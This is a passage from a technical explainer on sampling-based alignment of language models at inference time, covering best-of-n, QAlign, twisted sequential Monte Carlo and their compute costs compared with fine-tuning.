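Length causes a similar difficulty. Verdun and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which the tokens are independent and the reward is the average of per-token scores. Suppose each token is good half the time and we want responses with 60% good tokens. Their bound implies drawing at least 7 responses if each has 100 tokens, and at least 485 million if each has 1,000, because the average score of a long random response is almost always close to the mean. Choosing the better of two draws at every token would make 75% of the tokens good at any length. This token-level method works because an early token doesn't affect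 the value of later ones. That is rarely true of real rewards, and scoring every token with a large reward model takes a lot of compute.

### Markov chain sampling

Independent draws waste everything the sampler has already found. Faria and Smith's method, QAlign, instead revises one response repeatedly, in much the same way as the power-sampling program of Karan and Du, but with a reward:

1. Draw a response y from the base model.
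2. Choose a random position in y, keep the text before it, and let the base model write a new ending. Call the result y′.
3. Replace y with y′ with probability min{1, exp(λ·[r(y′) − r(y)])·|y|/|y′|}, where |y| is the length of y. Otherwise keep y.
4. Return to step 2, and record the response after every round.

Z cancels because the acceptance rule only compares two responses, and the base probabilities cancel because the base model proposes the change. QAlign therefore needs no access to the model's probabilities and could run on a commercial model that can continue a given text. In the long run, the chain visits each response in proportion to its probability under the product.

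Each round generates a new ending that is on average half a response long, so 1,024 rounds take about half as many tokens as 1,024 independent draws. But the rounds must run one after another, while independent draws can run in parallel. With 300-token responses at 100 tokens per second, the chain takes about 26 minutes to produce one answer.

Faria and Smith tested QAlign on Tülu-3-8B, an openly documented model, with its own reward model and λ = 2. They compared it with best-of-n, an unweighted majority vote, and a vote weighted by exp(λr). They also compared it with a majority vote among answers from the version of Tülu that its developers had tuned with DPO. Each method used 1,024 solutions per problem. On the instruction-following test IFEval, where answers have no fixed form, they chose the response most similar to the others instead of voting.

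| Test | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Weighted vote | QAlign | DPO model, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

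QAlign has the best average, but it beats the DPO model on only two of the five tests and trails it by less than one point on the other three. Most of its lead in the average comes from TruthfulQA. Matching a fine-tuned model without training is still a considerable result.

The figures are weaker evidence of whether QAlign samples the product accurately. Its final answer is also a vote over the responses in the chain, which puts best-of-n at a disadvantage because it relies on a single response. The weighted vote is a closer comparison because it targets the same product with the same exponent. With unlimited samples the two would agree, but on MATH500 they differ by five points, so at least one of them is still well short of its limit after 1,024 solutions. Faria and Smith set the exponent so that the chain would accept about half of the proposed changes on GSM8K training problems. That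 keeps the chain moving but may not give the most useful target.

In another experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model for mathematics, QAlign kept improving on GSM8K up to 4,096 solutions per problem. Best-of-n was ahead for a while but then got worse. This fits the earlier evidence on overoptimisation, because each extra draw raises best-of-n's effective exponent but leaves QAlign's unchanged.

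### Sequential Monte Carlo

QAlign discovers how good an opening was only after finishing the response. Sequential Monte Carlo tries to use that information earlier, by working on many unfinished responses at once. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a network to estimate the future weight W(s), which they call a twist function. Their sampler then works as follows:

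1. Start K copies of the prompt.
2. Extend each copy by one token from the base model.
3. Give each copy the weight W(s + token)/W(s), using the network's estimates.
4. Draw K copies from the current ones in proportion to these weights, with repetition allowed. Promising openings multiply and poor ones disappear.
5. Repeat until the responses are complete. For the last token, use the true exp(λr) in place of the estimate W(s + token), and select one response in proportion to the final weights.

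In the two-token example with a strict filter and K = 100, about 50 copies start with a and 50 with b. Resampling with accurate estimates of W changes these counts to about 2 and 98 before the second token. If the network gives both openings the same value, the counts stay at about 50 each. About 0.5 valid responses then start with a and 25 with b, so the final weights still restore the right proportions on average, but only about a quarter of the copies are valid. The estimate of Z is unbiased for any twist function. Bad estimates of W make the method less efficient, but a larger K can compensate. Without resampling before the end, the method reduces to soft best-of-n.

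Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues also improve step 2 by drawing the next token in proportion to p(token | s)·W(s + token), which is feasible if the network estimates W for the whole vocabulary at once. The sampler can also provide lower bounds on log Z, and upper bounds if an exact sample from the target is available. With both bounds, one can estimate the KL divergence between a fine-tuned policy and its target in both directions, and so detect good responses that training has dropped.

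Several papers develop this approach. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) treats reasoning as sampling chains of steps from the product and uses a learned reward model to approximate W. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) avoids this training by estimating W during generation. It resamples after blocks of text instead of single tokens and adds Markov chain moves to keep the copies from becoming identical. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the idea to diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps, and weighs several candidates for every copy at each step.

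### What each method costs

| Method | Needed in advance | Cost per answer | Changing λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | reward and a full training run | one response | new training run |
| Decoding-time realignment | one tuned model | one response from two models | at once, accurate near the trained value |
| Best-of-n | reward | n responses in parallel | only through n |
| Soft best-of-n | reward | n responses in parallel | at once, even on stored draws |
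| QAlign | reward | many partial responses in sequence | new chain |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | reward and an estimate of W | K responses in parallel | new estimate of W, unless the reward is yes-or-no |

Whether sampling or retraining takes less compute depends on the number of questions. Faria and Smith estimate that Tülu's DPO training took about 1.75 × 10^19 arithmetic operations. An 8-billion-parameter model uses roughly 5 × 10^12 operations to write 300 tokens, so 1,024 rounds of QAlign take about 2.5 × 10^15 per answer. The whole training run uses as much compute as 7,000 such answers, or about half that number if an equally large reward model is included. A public chatbot answers that many questions almost immediately, so retraining takes less compute in that case. Sampling is the better choice for a researcher who wants to try ten exponents on a few hundred prompts, or who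 has a private reward and no access to the model's weights.

None of the methods works well when the base model almost never produces a good answer. If it solves a problem once in a million attempts, a moderate exponent would be enough for the ideal product, but best-of-1,000 has only a 0.1% chance of drawing a solution. Soft best-of-n can only choose among the same failed samples. QAlign accepts or rejects wrong answers based on small differences in their scores, and with a yes-or-no check all wrong answers score the same, so the scores can't guide it toward a solution.

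Sequential Monte Carlo can do much better if progress can be detected before the solution is complete. Suppose that a solution requires twenty successive choices and the base model gets each right half the time, so it succeeds about once in a million attempts. With an estimate of W that detects a wrong choice immediately, sixteen copies are enough to succeed more than 99.9% of the time, because at least one copy almost always survives each choice and is then duplicated. But a network can learn such an estimate only from examples of success, or from easier problems that resemble this one.

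Fine-tuning also needs some successes, since it can't reinforce an answer that the policy never produces. But it stores what it learns in the weights, so a rare success on one prompt can change the network's behaviour on thousands of others. Methods that sample from a base model without fine-tuning have to repeat the search for every answer.
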